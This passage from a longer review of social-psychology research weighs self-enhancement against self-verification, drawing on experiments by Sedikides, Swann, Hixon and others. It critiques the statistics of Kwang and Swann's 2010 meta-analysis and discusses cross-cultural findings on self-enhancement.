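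Their reasons were mostly memories and habits. One student listed lying to their parents about where they went at night as a reason for being dishonest. When students explained a positive trait, 73% of their reasons supported having it, compared with 38% for a negative trait. The proportion of supporting reasons correlated strongly with the ratings (r = .72), so Sedikides and colleagues suggested that students based their ratings largely on these reasons. But that figure pools students who considered positive traits with students who considered negative ones. The two groups differed greatly in both reasons and ratings, which alone would produce a high correlation. Within each group the correlation was much weaker (.27 for positive traits and .40 for negative ones) and not statistically significant.

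### Writing it down

The first experiment did not establish what caused the difference. Students who explained themselves may have thought for longer than those who listed uses for a brick, or thinking carefully about anybody's character may make people less generous. So in a second experiment Sedikides and colleagues gave everyone three minutes per trait and varied four things among 160 students. The students explained or described either themselves or an acquaintance, in writing or in their heads, on positive or negative traits. Another 20 students listed uses for objects as before.

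Explaining reduced self-enhancement only when students wrote about themselves. Averaged over writing and thinking, students who explained themselves rated their positive traits at 11.68 and their negative traits at 4.62, while those who described themselves gave 12.63 and 3.92. The difference was larger among students who wrote. Among those who only thought, explaining and describing had much the same effect. Explaining an acquaintance rather than describing them made no difference to how students rated that person.

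The authors suggest that writing fixes passing thoughts and commits people to what they write. The correlation between reasons and ratings was also more convincing this time, at .63 for positive traits and .61 for negative ones. It can't show whether the reasons led to the ratings or the other way round.

This second experiment divided its 160 students among 16 conditions, which left ten in each. With so few people per condition, a result that depends on four factors at once could easily change in a larger sample. The core finding is better supported, because it appeared in both experiments and because students in the second who explained in writing rated themselves less favourably, on good and bad traits alike, than the describers and object-listers combined.

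By contrast, students who described in writing how much of each trait they had gave themselves nearly the same ratings as students who had written about spoons. A third experiment provided evidence that explaining works by making people less certain about themselves.

None of this shows that explaining brings people closer to the truth. Nobody measured how honest or kind the students were, so a lower rating may have been more accurate or less accurate. Sedikides and colleagues attribute the effect partly to unpleasant thoughts weighing more heavily than pleasant ones, which would make people too hard on themselves if they considered both sides for long enough. They also point out that students who already rated themselves near the top of the scale had more room to go down than up.

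The objection to the 1993 experiments also applies here. The researchers chose traits that students typically believed they had, and did not measure each participant's self-view beforehand. Explaining could therefore have weakened either the wish for praise or the wish for confirmation. If it made students less certain of their honesty, it should also have made them less eager to confirm it, because self-verification theorists expect people to defend only the self-views they hold firmly. The experiments show that explaining lowers favourable self-ratings, but calling this a limit on self-enhancement is an interpretation.

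People with low self-esteem provide a better test of what describing oneself does. In *When Does Introspection Bear Fruit?*, Hixon and Swann (1993) had undergraduates with low self-esteem think about how sociable, likeable and interesting they were while judging the accuracy of two evaluations of themselves, one flattering and one critical, supposedly written by graduate students. The students endorsed the critical one. In another experiment in the paper, people who had time to reflect on themselves gave self-ratings that matched their friends' opinions of them particularly well.

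So describing oneself seems to strengthen a person's existing self-view, as self-verification predicts, and for someone with low self-esteem that view is unfavourable. The agreement with friends suggests that reflection can also help people see themselves accurately, though friends may have formed their opinions partly from what people tell them about themselves. However, Hixon and Swann's students were judging which evaluation was more accurate, not which they would rather have received.

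## Can people dislike criticism and still believe it?

People can think a criticism is accurate and still wish they had never heard it. Shrauger argued that self-enhancement governs how people feel about feedback but not what they think of it. If this is right, a woman who considers herself awkward around other people will believe an evaluator who finds her awkward, but the evaluation will make her feel worse.

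Shrauger had compared studies that measured thoughts with studies that measured feelings, but those studies also differed in their procedures, and any of these differences could have produced the pattern. Swann and colleagues complained that he had no direct evidence for his idea and little theory about why thoughts and feelings should diverge, and in 1987 they tried to supply both.

### A speech behind a one-way mirror

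The researchers gave a large group of introductory psychology students a questionnaire on social self-esteem, with statements such as "I have no doubts about my social competence". They recruited 106 students who had scored in the top or bottom fifth, and later dropped five who had become suspicious of the experiment.

An experimenter told each student that the study was about the accuracy of first impressions based on body language alone. The student then read aloud some unremarkable passages from Desmond Morris's *The Naked Ape* while another student supposedly watched through a soundproof one-way mirror. Five minutes later the experimenter, who did not know the student's questionnaire score, brought in a handwritten evaluation that the researchers had composed beforehand.

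In the favourable version, the evaluator wrote that the student seemed socially self-confident, was probably at ease with people he or she didn't know well, and had little doubt of his or her social competence. The unfavourable version mildly reversed each statement: the student seemed "somewhat uncomfortable and anxious" around strangers and appeared to have some doubts about his or her social competence. Both versions concerned the same trait as the questionnaire, and neither hinted that the evaluator liked or disliked the student, so the criticism did not come with an open rejection.

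Students then answered questions about their beliefs and their mood, with beliefs first in half of the questionnaires and mood first in the other half. Five questions measured how accurate they thought the evaluation was. A standard checklist measured depression, hostility and anxiety, and two more questions measured how much students liked the evaluator. The table gives the average scores. Higher scores on the mood scales mean a better mood, for example less depression.

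| Measure (possible range) | Positive self-view, praised | Positive self-view, criticised | Negative self-view, praised | Negative self-view, criticised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the evaluation (5–45) | 32.45 | 10.50 | 20.62 | 29.22 |
| Overall mood (0–89) | 67.09 | 55.05 | 59.85 | 51.97 |
| Depression (0–40, higher is less) | 29.41 | 24.21 | 26.85 | 22.70 |
| Hostility (0–28, higher is less) | 21.59 | 17.37 | 19.92 | 18.94 |
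| Anxiety (0–21, higher is less) | 16.09 | 13.47 | 13.08 | 10.33 |
| Liking for the evaluator (2–18) | 12.90 | 7.00 | 12.92 | 10.07 |

### What the students believed and how they felt

Students with positive self-views rated praise about 22 points more accurate than criticism, while those with negative self-views rated criticism about 9 points more accurate than praise. Students therefore tended to believe evaluations that matched their self-views. This match (the interaction between self-view and valence) accounted for 88% of the systematic variance in accuracy ratings, and valence alone for 5%. Systematic variance is the variation explained by the experiment's factors, so it excludes differences among students in the same condition.

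The other questions about belief gave similar results. For instance, students with negative self-views attributed praise to the evaluator's personal way of judging people more than they did criticism (6.13 against 4.50 on a nine-point scale).

Students in both groups were less depressed, hostile and anxious after praise than after criticism, and no mood measure showed a reliable interaction between self-view and feedback. So criticism made the students with negative self-views feel worse than praise did, even though they believed the criticism more.

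The gap in overall mood between praise and criticism was smaller for these students, at about 8 points compared with 12 for the others. The popular version of self-enhancement theory implies that they should have reacted most strongly, because people with low self-esteem should especially want to raise it. Swann and colleagues concluded that both groups like praise about equally. But with around 25 students in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference, and agreeing with a criticism may make it hurt a little less.

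How much students liked the evaluator depended mostly on whether the evaluation was favorable, which accounted for 67% of the systematic variance, and less on whether it matched their self-view, which accounted for 9%. Both groups liked an evaluator who praised them about equally, at about 12.9, but students who shared the critic's opinion of them disliked the critic less than students who did not. This makes sense if people like someone partly because of the mood that person puts them in and partly because the person seems to judge well.

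Swann and colleagues used factor analysis, which groups measures that rise and fall together, to check whether belief and mood were separate. The belief measures formed one group and the mood measures another, and the two groups were only weakly correlated (about .24). Only liking for the evaluator belonged partly to both.

### Why the bad mood faded

The order of the questionnaires affected mood but not belief. When students reported their mood first, overall mood scores were 65.16 for those who had received praise and 50.48 for those who had received criticism. When they answered the questions about belief first, the scores were 61.86 and 56.85. This gap was a third the size of the other and too small to be reliable. These students still liked the praising evaluator more, but by a smaller margin than those who reported their mood first.

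Swann and colleagues considered several reasons why the students' moods faded. The moods may have worn off while students filled in the other questionnaire, or thinking about whether the evaluation was true may have weakened them. They ruled out the idea that students noticed a conflict between their thoughts and feelings and tried to resolve it, because students with positive self-views had no such conflict and their moods faded too. To separate the other two explanations, a study would need a group who spent the same few minutes on something unrelated.

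A person's belief in a criticism seems to outlast the distress it causes. Swann and colleagues suspected that this can harm people with negative self-views, who may persuade themselves that criticism is desirable because it is trustworthy and predictable, choose partners who criticize them, and become depressed as a result. The experiment did not follow participants long enough to test this.

### Believing criticism because it is true

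Students with negative self-views may have believed the criticism because it was right. Swann and colleagues had two observers watch the speeches and rate how sociable and confident the students were. The observers rated the students with positive self-views higher, and guessed better than chance which students had high self-esteem. A nervous student could therefore agree that she looked nervous without wanting her view of herself confirmed.

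Someone who already thinks that she comes across badly will find praise hard to believe, even if she is wrong about herself. The accuracy ratings are strong evidence that people judge feedback by comparing it with their self-views, but much weaker evidence that they want those views confirmed.

In 1987 Swann and colleagues measured how certain students were of their self-views and found that certainty made no difference to any of the results. This also does not fit well with the idea that self-verification governs the self-views people are sure of. It is easier to explain if the students were just judging what was likely to be true, although certainty should arguably have affected that judgement too.

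The students with negative self-views scored only slightly below the middle of the scale on average. The questionnaire's scores ran from 16 to 80, with a midpoint of 48, and these students averaged 46, while the students with positive self-views averaged 70. Swann and colleagues used this to explain why praise was rated slightly more accurate than criticism overall. They argued that the praise matched the confident students' self-views very well, while the criticism matched the others' only roughly.

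That explanation is plausible, and it suggests that a group with lower self-esteem would have believed the criticism even more. But it also limits the finding about mood, because the experiment included few people who were convinced that they were socially inept. Those are the people who should find it comforting to have their self-view confirmed, if anyone does. The experiment shows how people with some social doubts feel when a stranger notices those doubts.

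The mood scores also depend on what students were willing to report. A student who has just read that she seems anxious might report more anxiety than she feels, because the evaluation suggested the word to her. Ayduk and colleagues argue that earlier self-verification researchers relied only on reported feelings, which people consciously regulate and may adjust to make a good impression. They propose measuring emotional responses that people control less.

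### Exams and anagrams

An earlier field study had produced evidence against Shrauger's view. In 1984 Moreland and Sweeney asked students how they felt after getting their midterm exam scores and what they thought of the exam. Swann and colleagues described the findings as complicated, but said that both thoughts and feelings favoured self-enhancement. Students with low self-esteem generally thought that good results described them better than bad ones did.

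Swann and colleagues replied that Moreland and Sweeney had divided their students at the median. Because most students have fairly high self-esteem, many in the lower half probably thought well of themselves, and would have rejected a bad mark because it contradicted their self-view. This is reasonable, especially since even the bottom fifth of the Texas students averaged close to the midpoint of their scale, but Swann and colleagues did not show that the students in question had positive self-views. The exam also had real consequences, and people may be slower to believe bad news that affects their lives than a stranger's remark about how they read aloud.

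A later experiment supported Shrauger with more people and a test of ability instead of an impression of someone's manner. In *Self-Consistency, self-enhancement, and accuracy in reactions to feedback* (1995), Jussim and colleagues gave 172 people positive or negative feedback on an anagram test. People felt better after positive feedback, but those with low self-esteem thought negative feedback more accurate and took more responsibility for it. Those with high self-esteem did the same with positive feedback.

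Jussim and colleagues also measured whether people revised their opinions of themselves, which Swann and colleagues had not done, and distinguished this from believing the feedback. People with high self-esteem rated themselves higher and expected to do better in future, and so did people who had received positive feedback. Jussim and colleagues took the effect of self-esteem as a sign of self-consistency and the effect of feedback as a sign of accuracy, since someone who wants to be accurate should learn from a test result.

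The feedback effect may not show that people believed the bad news. Everyone in the experiment received either good or bad news, so the people who got good news could have ended up with higher opinions of themselves because they believed it while the others ignored the bad news, which would be self-enhancement. Comparing them with a third group that received no feedback would show whether bad news lowered people's opinions of themselves.

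Feelings do not always depend only on whether feedback is positive or negative. In *The Effects of Self-Esteem and Expectancies for Success on Affective Reactions*, Midkiff and Griffin (1992) studied 132 students and found that their feelings about an achievement depended jointly on their self-esteem, how well they had expected to do, and whether that expectation had come true. They suggested that such feelings may help people keep their existing level of self-esteem, which is closer to self-consistency than to self-enhancement. The students in the 1987 experiment had little reason to expect any particular evaluation from a stranger behind a mirror, so their expectations had less chance to affect their moods.

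### A quick reaction and a slower comparison

Both theories had assumed that a single mental system keeps a person's thoughts, feelings and actions consistent with one another. Swann and colleagues proposed instead that thoughts and feelings come from two partly independent systems. A person only has to recognise that an evaluation is unfavourable to feel hurt by it. This rough reaction is fast, which would be useful when danger is close. Deciding whether the evaluation is true takes longer, because she has to search her memory for what she knows about herself and compare that with the evaluation.

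The 1987 experiment could not test the claim about speed. Students read their evaluations without hurrying, and their beliefs were the same whether they reported them immediately or after the mood checklist. A test would need to interrupt the slower step, in which people compare feedback with their view of themselves. People with negative self-views should then prefer praise, because they would know that it was favourable but would not yet have noticed that it didn't fit.

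In *The Fleeting Gleam of Praise* (1990), Swann, Hixon and two colleagues had people choose whether to interact with an evaluator who had judged them favourably or one who had judged them unfavourably. When they had to choose quickly, they picked the favourable evaluator whatever they thought of themselves. When they had time to think, those with negative self-views picked the unfavourable one. Rehearsing a phone number while choosing had much the same effect as hurrying. The rehearsal result matters because hurrying may change people's choices for many reasons, whereas rehearsing takes up their attention without reducing their time.

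Hixon and Swann followed this up in 1993. In three of their four experiments, students had a limited time to read a favourable evaluation of themselves, which averaged 8.33 out of 10, and an unfavourable one, which averaged 5. They then rated how accurate each evaluation was or, in the last of these experiments, how much they would like to meet each evaluator for a short chat. The table gives the results for students in the bottom fifth on social self-esteem.

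| What students did | Time to reflect | Favourable evaluation | Unfavourable evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated accuracy (−5 to +5) | 10 seconds | 2.18 | −0.91 |
| | 45 seconds | 2.25 | 1.17 |
| Rated accuracy while thinking about what kind of person they were | 10 seconds | 2.73 | 0.73 |
| | 45 seconds | 1.11 | 2.11 |
| Rated accuracy while thinking about why they were that kind of person | 10 seconds | 2.10 | 1.30 |
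| | 45 seconds | 2.33 | −0.34 |
| Rated how much they wanted to meet the evaluator (0 to 10) | 10 seconds | 7.38 | 5.92 |
| | 45 seconds | 6.46 | 6.31 |
| | 3 minutes | 7.86 | 6.21 |

In the first experiment, students with negative self-views who had ten seconds thought the favourable evaluation was much more accurate than the unfavourable one. With 45 seconds, they no longer reliably rated one as more accurate than the other. Their opinion of the praise had hardly changed, but they found the criticism more believable. Students with positive self-views preferred the favourable evaluation regardless of how much time they had.

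Students who had 45 seconds to think about what kind of person they were rated the criticism a point more accurate than the praise, but there were only nine of them and the difference was not statistically reliable. Students with negative self-views did not reliably favour the criticism in any of these three experiments. Hixon and Swann respond that the absolute scores depend on details such as the wording of the evaluations, and that their theory concerns differences between conditions. This is a fair defence of the claim that reflection weakens the appeal of praise, but it does not support the stronger claim that people who think badly of themselves end up preferring criticism. The accuracy ratings of 1987 and the choices of 1990 are better evidence for that claim.

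### What divided attention leaves alone

In the remaining experiment, Hixon and Swann recruited 45 women with low opinions of themselves, and each brought a friend. The women rated themselves on intelligence, looks, athletic ability, social skill and artistic ability, with 20 seconds for each question. Some had to keep an eight-digit number in mind at the same time, to occupy their attention. The friends rated the women on the same qualities in another room.

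The women's ratings of themselves agreed less with their friends' ratings of them when they had to remember the number (an average correlation of .43, compared with .71 without it). Their ratings were also more flattering on social skill and artistic ability, but there was no reliable difference on intelligence, looks or athletic ability. Women without a number rated their own social skill 0.83 points lower than their friends rated it, while women with a number rated it 0.32 points higher.

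Hixon and Swann suspect that people feel free to inflate their opinion of qualities that nobody can easily check, but not of those that test scores, trophies or mirrors could contradict. This may be true, but it is hard to reconcile with the theory. If distracted people couldn't consult what they knew about themselves and just accepted whatever was favourable, they should have inflated everything. To hold back from inflating their athletic ability, they must still have had some sense of what the evidence would support.

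### Thinking about why, and thinking for longer

Students with negative self-views who spent 45 seconds thinking about why they were the kind of person they were did not find the criticism more credible as a result. They rated the favourable evaluation 2.67 points more accurate than the unfavourable one. Hixon and Swann presume that the students used the time to explain away the unflattering things they knew about themselves.

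In experiments by Sedikides, Horton and Gregg, the students who became more modest by explaining themselves had to write reasons on both sides. Hixon and Swann's students had less than a minute, wrote nothing, and were free to think only of excuses. They also started with low opinions of themselves, so they had more to explain away.

The men who had three minutes were about as keen on the favourable evaluator as those who had ten seconds. This result is the hardest to explain with a theory that has only two steps, a quick reaction and a slower comparison. If reflection only gave people access to their self-views, more of it should not have made them less willing to meet the critic.

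Hixon and Swann had predicted this. Swann had already proposed a further step in which people weigh the consequences of their choice. The men were choosing another student to chat with for 15 to 20 minutes, so being seen accurately would bring them little benefit, and they might as well enjoy the company of someone who thought well of them. On this account, when more is at stake, people should turn towards the critic as they think for longer. In a companion study with moderate stakes, Hixon and Swann found that preferences moved in that direction, but the trend was not statistically reliable.

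## Which motive is strongest when all the experiments are added up?

Kwang and Swann compared self-enhancement with self-verification in a 2010 meta-analysis and found that neither was stronger on every measure. A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, which makes it harder for supporters of either theory to pick only the experiments that suit them. Kwang and Swann left out self-assessment because they found far fewer studies of it, so their work can't rank all the motives.

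### The claim they were testing

Kwang and Swann were arguing against the view that self-enhancement is "prepotent", meaning that it overrides other motives. They attributed this view to Sedikides and Gregg's *Self-Enhancement* (2008), but Sedikides and Gregg expressly decline to take a position on whether self-enhancement comes before other motives. They call it "a cornerstone of human psychology" because, they say, it exists in every culture.

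Constantine Sedikides and Aiden Gregg compare self-enhancement to eating. People eat less when food is scarce, and sometimes hold back to work up an appetite, but that doesn't make hunger a minor drive. Similarly, people can flatter themselves only as far as the facts allow, so they overrate themselves more on vague traits such as idealism than on traits that are easy to check, such as punctuality. People may also ask for honest feedback now in the hope of having better grounds for pride later, which Sedikides and Gregg call tactical self-enhancement.

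The idea of tactical self-enhancement makes the theory hard to refute. If seeking praise counts as open self-enhancement and seeking criticism counts as tactical self-enhancement, neither choice can be evidence against the motive. Kwang and Swann tested a simpler claim, that even people who think badly of themselves will prefer praise in the moment. This is closer to what Sedikides, Skowronski and Gaertner wrote in 2004, when they judged self-enhancement to be stronger than self-verification.

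### What they counted

Kwang and Swann searched databases and the reference lists of earlier reviews, and asked researchers for articles they might have missed. For each study that reported enough information, they calculated one effect size for self-enhancement (the main effect of valence) and one for self-verification (the interaction between valence and self-view). They averaged each kind, giving more weight to larger studies.

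They did this first with every study they could use, and again after removing those they thought did not test the two theories fairly. They removed most of these because they did not meet the conditions for a fair test described earlier. They also removed two studies that statistically adjusted for how well participants expected to do, because a self-view presumably works by shaping such expectations. They removed four more that measured how long people persisted at a task, because someone may persist either to enjoy her success or to disprove a criticism.

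The table gives the averages as r. "Belief" includes how accurate people thought the feedback was, how they explained their successes and failures, and what they remembered. "Feeling" includes mood, satisfaction and liking for the evaluator.

| What the studies measured | Studies admitted | Self-enhancement | Self-verification | The two averages before removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 38 | .18 | .30 | .19 and .25 |
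| Feeling | 25 | .29 | .13 | .26 and .13 |
| Feedback seeking | 19 | .22 | .25 | .19 and .25 |
| Relationship quality, rejection likely | 10 | .31 | .08 | .32 and .08 |
| Relationship quality, rejection unlikely | 5 | .05 | .19 | .15 and .17 |

The first two rows fit Shrauger's division between feelings and thoughts. The table as a whole counts against the claim that self-enhancement routinely overrides self-verification.

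Removing studies made the most difference in the last row, where it turned a near tie into a lead for self-verification. One of the two studies removed there had 265 participants and an enhancement effect of .65. Kwang and Swann dropped it because it measured whether people thought their spouses confirmed their self-views, not whether the spouses actually did. This is a sensible reason, but the result depends on that decision, and Swann was judging tests of his own theory.

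### Counting people or counting studies

To test whether the gaps could be due to chance, Kwang and Swann calculated t, the average gap divided by its standard error. The standard error estimates how much the average would vary if researchers repeated the studies. Researchers usually treat a t of about 2 as reliable, or nearer 3 when there are only five studies, and Kwang and Swann's t for satisfaction among dating couples was 282.

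These t values are far too large because they come from dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of participants. For feeling, the average gap was .152, and the gaps had a standard deviation of .25. Dividing .25 by the square root of 4,112 gives a standard error of .0039 and a t of 39. But the 4,112 participants supplied only 25 gaps, one for each study. Estimating what a new set of studies would find requires dividing by the square root of 25, which gives a standard error of .05 and a t of 3.

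| What the studies measured | Average gap | Reported t | t with studies as the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Verification ahead by .12 | 17.4 | 2.8 |
| Feeling | Enhancement ahead by .15 | 39.1 | 3.0 |
| Feedback seeking | Verification ahead by .03 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Relationship quality, rejection likely | Enhancement ahead by .23 | 33.7 | 2.7 |
| Relationship quality, rejection unlikely | Verification ahead by .14 | 49.7 | 4.0 |

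The figures for belief need a further correction because the reported t covers all 45 studies in Kwang and Swann's table, including the seven they had removed. For all 45, the gap is .067 and t, with studies as the unit, is about 1.7, which is not statistically significant. The gap of .12 and the t of 2.8 come from recalculating with the 38 studies they kept. The evidence that self-verification leads on belief therefore depends on accepting the removals.

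This rough check treats the studies as independent, although the same research groups ran several of them and some participants appear in more than one row. It still shows that self-verification's lead in feedback seeking, the measure closest to what people want, is too small to mean anything. The other leads remain, but they are much less certain than the published figures suggest.

### A contradiction about accuracy

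Kwang and Swann write that self-enhancement had a larger effect than self-verification on how accurate people thought feedback was. But they tested this on all 19 accuracy studies, including four they had removed. In the full set, the averages are .27 for self-enhancement and .20 for self-verification. In the 15 studies they kept, the two are practically tied, at .31 and .33.

Self-verification's lead on belief therefore comes mainly from studies of how people explain success and failure, where the averages are .14 and .27. There, people with low opinions of themselves were more likely than others to blame themselves for failure and to credit success to luck or other outside causes. This doesn't necessarily mean they wanted to fail, since a student who has usually done badly at mathematics has some reason to think a good mark was a fluke.

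### What people choose and what they say they would like

Kwang and Swann found that the stronger motive in feedback seeking depended on the task. When people rated how much they would like to read each evaluation, self-enhancement was stronger (.41 versus .27). When they had to choose which feedback to see, self-verification was stronger (.32 versus .18). Kwang and Swann concluded that self-verification prevails in actual choice.

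The .18 seems to be a mistake. None of the six studies of feedback choice was removed, and their listed effects average .11, the same figure given before the removals. Correcting it to .11 widens self-verification's lead on choice, and with studies as the unit of analysis, that lead has a t of about 2.8. Self-enhancement's lead on ratings is much weaker and depends heavily on one study of 76 people, by Silvera and Seger, with an enhancement effect of .90. Without that study, the averages on ratings are .33 and .28.

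A larger difficulty with the comparison is that Swann was an author of ten of the 19 feedback-seeking studies, and his results for self-enhancement differ from everyone else's. Self-verification averages about the same in his ten studies (.23) as in the other nine (.26), but self-enhancement averages .05 in his and .37 in the others.

This may have more to do with method than with the researchers. Swann and his colleagues ran five of the six studies of feedback choice, and other researchers ran most of those that used ratings, so it's impossible to tell whether the method or the laboratory made the difference. The way the effects were recorded may also have contributed. Five of his ten studies have an enhancement effect of exactly .00, probably because the original articles reported no significant effect and gave no figure. If so, the real effects may have been small but positive. The 19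 studies do support the conclusion that people with low opinions of themselves are less keen on praise than others are, whoever runs the experiment.

### When criticism might mean rejection

Rudich and Vallacher ran the experiment that Kwang and Swann removed because it mixed criticism with rejection. Its participants thought the critical evaluator was likely to reject them. The enhancement effect was .60 and the verification effect was −.62, so people with negative self-views preferred the favourable evaluator even more strongly than people with positive self-views did.

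Kwang and Swann therefore sorted studies of couples by how much a poor opinion would threaten the relationship. They put all dating couples in the high-risk group, because they regard dating as a long test that partners must pass. They also included married people whose spouses judged their general worth, or qualities such as warmth and thoughtfulness. A husband can live more easily with his wife's low opinion of his tennis than with her thinking he is cold. The low-risk group was married people whose spouses judged more specific qualities.

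The sorting makes sense, but Katz and Beach's study of dating fits it badly. Its verification effect was .88, the largest in either group of couples, where Kwang and Swann's account would predict one of the smallest. An effect that large is hard to believe in this kind of research. Without it, the average verification effect among the high-risk studies drops from .08 to about −.04, which would fit Kwang and Swann's account better.

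Two studies by Neff and Karney offer a cleaner comparison, because the same spouses appear in both groups. When spouses agreed about specific qualities, their marriages were somewhat less likely to end in divorce (verification effects of .14 and .17). Agreement about a spouse's general worth made almost no difference (.03 and −.06), and thinking highly of a spouse's general worth did little to prevent divorce either (enhancement effects of .08 and .03). In these marriages, judging someone's general worth seems to have weakened self-verification without making self-enhancement matter much.

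None of the relationship studies assigned couples their opinions of each other, which limits what the studies can prove. Happy couples probably think well of each other because they are happy, which would produce an enhancement effect even if praise did nothing for the relationship. Campbell, Lackenbauer and Muise did find, as the theory of rejection risk predicts, that the longer couples had been together, the more they preferred confirming to flattering feedback, even when their self-views were negative.

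### Seven people in ten

In their review, Kwang and Swann also argued that dozens of other studies that never measured self-views may have mistaken self-verification for self-enhancement, because roughly 70% of people in an unselected sample have positive self-views. García-Arch, Friedrich and colleagues raised a similar worry in 2024 about research on how people revise their self-views. Favourable feedback tends to agree with what healthy people already think of themselves, which may hide the effect of its valence.

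The objection is right about many individual studies, but it can't explain self-enhancement away. Kwang and Swann included only studies that had measured self-views, and the enhancement effect still averaged .29 for feelings and .22 for feedback seeking. Some doubt remains because a group with "low" self-esteem often has middling self-views, as the Texas students in the 1987 experiment did. Praise may fit such people's self-views no worse than criticism does, so some apparent self-enhancement could still be confirmation of a fairly good opinion of themselves.

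The wish for confirmation can explain why many people keep a high opinion of themselves, but not how they formed it. Sedikides and Gregg cite research in which drivers who were in hospital after causing accidents still thought that they drove no worse than other people. But people can form an inflated opinion without wanting one. They tend to think they are better than average at riding a bicycle and worse than average at riding a unicycle. They seem to consider how easy or hard they find the task and forget that others find it just as easy or hard. Sedikides and Gregg accept that such errors explain part of people's inflated self-ratings, but not all of it, because people inflate themselves more on the traits that matter to them.

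Self-enhancement clearly led on feelings, and a defender might also argue that feelings are the best evidence of what people really want. Kwang and Swann, anticipating this argument, saw no reason to trust feelings over choices. Like Swann and Bosson, they also suspected that people value praise for what usually comes with it. Their first point is fair, since people often ask for news that they expect to dislike. The second, as they admit, still needs testing. Later, Ashokkumar and Swann cited the meta-analysis as evidence that people like favourable feedback better, even when it seems too favourable. They added that infants of about five months prefer smiling faces. Children that young presumably have no self-view to confirm, so the taste for approval must have some other source.

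### Would people take praise from an expert?

The meta-analysis found verification effects in people's responses, but it doesn't establish what causes them. Gregg (2009), in *Is Identity Per Se Irrelevant?*, called the evidence for self-verification "weak and circumstantial". He preferred the explanation that people with negative self-views would like praise but can't believe it.

If Gregg is right, people should lose their preference for confirming feedback when the contradicting feedback comes from someone they trust. Szumowska, Wójcik and colleagues tested this in two preregistered studies with 342 adults (*Says Who?*, 2022). Participants with positive or negative views of their social skills received both favourable and unfavourable feedback on them. The feedback that contradicted their self-view came from either a student or an experienced psychologist. Participants preferred the confirming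 feedback when the contradicting feedback came from the student. When it came from the psychologist, this preference disappeared, and in the first study it reversed.

This is awkward for self-verification theory. Someone who mainly wanted a stable self-view should find an expert's contradiction more threatening than a student's, because it is harder to dismiss. Szumowska and colleagues concluded that credibility often drives the effect. In *Self-verification and the perceived reliability of uncertain feedback sources*, Markant interprets the earlier research in much the same way, suggesting that people who want an accurate view of themselves start to doubt a source that contradicts what they already think.

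If so, part of the .25 for feedback seeking may reflect self-assessment, the motive that Kwang and Swann left out. But the result doesn't rule out self-verification. People may want a psychologist's opinion of their social skills, whatever it is, out of curiosity or deference. Few of the people whose opinions matter in ordinary life, such as spouses and friends, are experts on the person they judge.

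### Evidence from other cultures

Psychologists have also argued about whether self-enhancement is a universal human motive or one specific to Western cultures. Kwang and Swann's review can't settle this. They used only the American sample from one study that compared cultures. The wider research is mostly about whether people rate themselves too highly, which is a different question from what people with negative self-views want to hear.

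Sedikides and Gregg accept that East Asians describe themselves more negatively than Westerners do and are less inclined to take credit for success or blame circumstances for failure. They argue that the underlying motive is the same. In their meta-analyses, people from both East and West rated themselves above average on qualities they considered important. Heine, Kitayama and Hamamura (2007), in *Which studies test whether self-enhancement is pancultural?*, replied that this conclusion depends on one method. Other methods gave conflicting results, and when they analysed all the studies together, they found no support for universal self-enhancement.

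Their criticism has some force, because people rate almost any individual more favourably than a group. Sedikides and Gregg mention this themselves when they discuss why self-ratings come out above average. When a Japanese student rates herself above the average student, her rating may therefore have little to do with self-regard. But this general tendency alone would not explain why she does this more for qualities she values.

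In 2015 Sedikides, Gaertner and Cai offered another explanation, that norms of modesty hide the motive. They reported that East Asians have lower self-esteem than Westerners, but that the difference disappears when researchers control for modesty. East Asians also promoted themselves in competitive settings and played themselves down in cooperative ones, and gained more when someone else praised them. These findings fit a motive that people express when custom permits, but they don't prove it, because modesty overlaps with a low opinion of oneself. If modesty questionnaires partly measure low self-regard, controlling for modesty will remove some of the real difference in self-esteem.

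Most of this argument has compared East Asia with North America. A common explanation for the difference is that East Asians see themselves as interdependent, or defined by their relationships, and so have less reason to stand out. Latin Americans also tend to see themselves this way, which makes them a useful test. Salvador and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Enhancement in Latin America*, found that Latin Americans do enhance themselves. In one study, Ecuadorians did so more strongly when prompted to think about interdependence than when prompted to think about independence, while European Americans did not show this pattern. So interdependence can't suppress self-enhancement in general, and East Asians' greater modesty must come from something more particular to East Asia.

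## What makes people switch from one motive to another?

The studies Kwang and Swann averaged had very different results, partly because experimenters put people in different situations. People lean towards praise when they risk rejection or have no time to think. Their response also depends on whether they like how they stand on the trait being judged, how sure they are of where they stand, how much they care about it, and whether they think they can change it.

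### Strengths and weaknesses

Swann and colleagues began their 1989 studies with a survey of 486 students, who compared themselves with other students on intellectual ability, sport, looks, art and music, and social skill. Most students saw both good and bad in themselves. Among the 10% with the lowest self-esteem, 80% thought they were above average on at least one quality, and among the 10% with the highest, 65% thought they were below average on at least one. The five ratings correlated only weakly with one another (about .2), so how students rated themselves on one quality was a poor guide to how they rated themselves on the others.

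Swann and colleagues proposed that everyone is both a self-enhancer and a self-verifier, and that which motive shows depends on the topic. Other psychologists had supposed that some people are self-enhancers and others self-verifiers. Someone who can choose the topic can satisfy both motives by asking about a quality she likes in herself, as the essay writer could by asking about her drawings. If she has to hear about a weakness, she can't satisfy both, and Swann and colleagues expected her to prefer confirmation, provided she was certain it was a weakness.

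In the first study, 42 women answered questionnaires, and an experimenter typed their answers into a computer that made noises for 17 seconds as if it were analysing their personalities. Each woman ranked the five qualities by how much she wanted to read the computer's feedback on them. Then, for each quality, she picked two questions from a list of six, three inviting good news ("What is this person's greatest asset at sports and games?") and three inviting bad news ("In the area of sports, what is this person's largest problem?").

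The main analysis covered the 20 women who rated their best quality clearly above average and their worst clearly below. Half of them most wanted to hear about their best quality, and only one most wanted to hear about her worst. They picked an average of 1.30 favourable and 0.70 unfavourable questions about their best quality, and 0.75 favourable and 1.25 unfavourable questions about their worst. Women with low self-esteem also preferred to hear about their best quality, and self-esteem made no difference to the kind of question women picked.

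The reversal is modest. These women asked for bad news about their weaknesses 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = .056). Among all 42 women, 29% of whom rated even their worst quality as above average, there was no preference for bad news about that quality. This doesn't refute Swann and colleagues, who had predicted that only people with clearly negative self-views would seek unfavourable feedback, but it does mean that a slight weakness is not enough to make people seek it.

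We can also interpret the questions another way. A woman who thinks she is hopeless at sport may find it silly to ask about her greatest asset in it, and may ask about her biggest problem because she wants to fix it. Swann and colleagues accept that people with low self-esteem probably sometimes ask about their weaknesses to improve.

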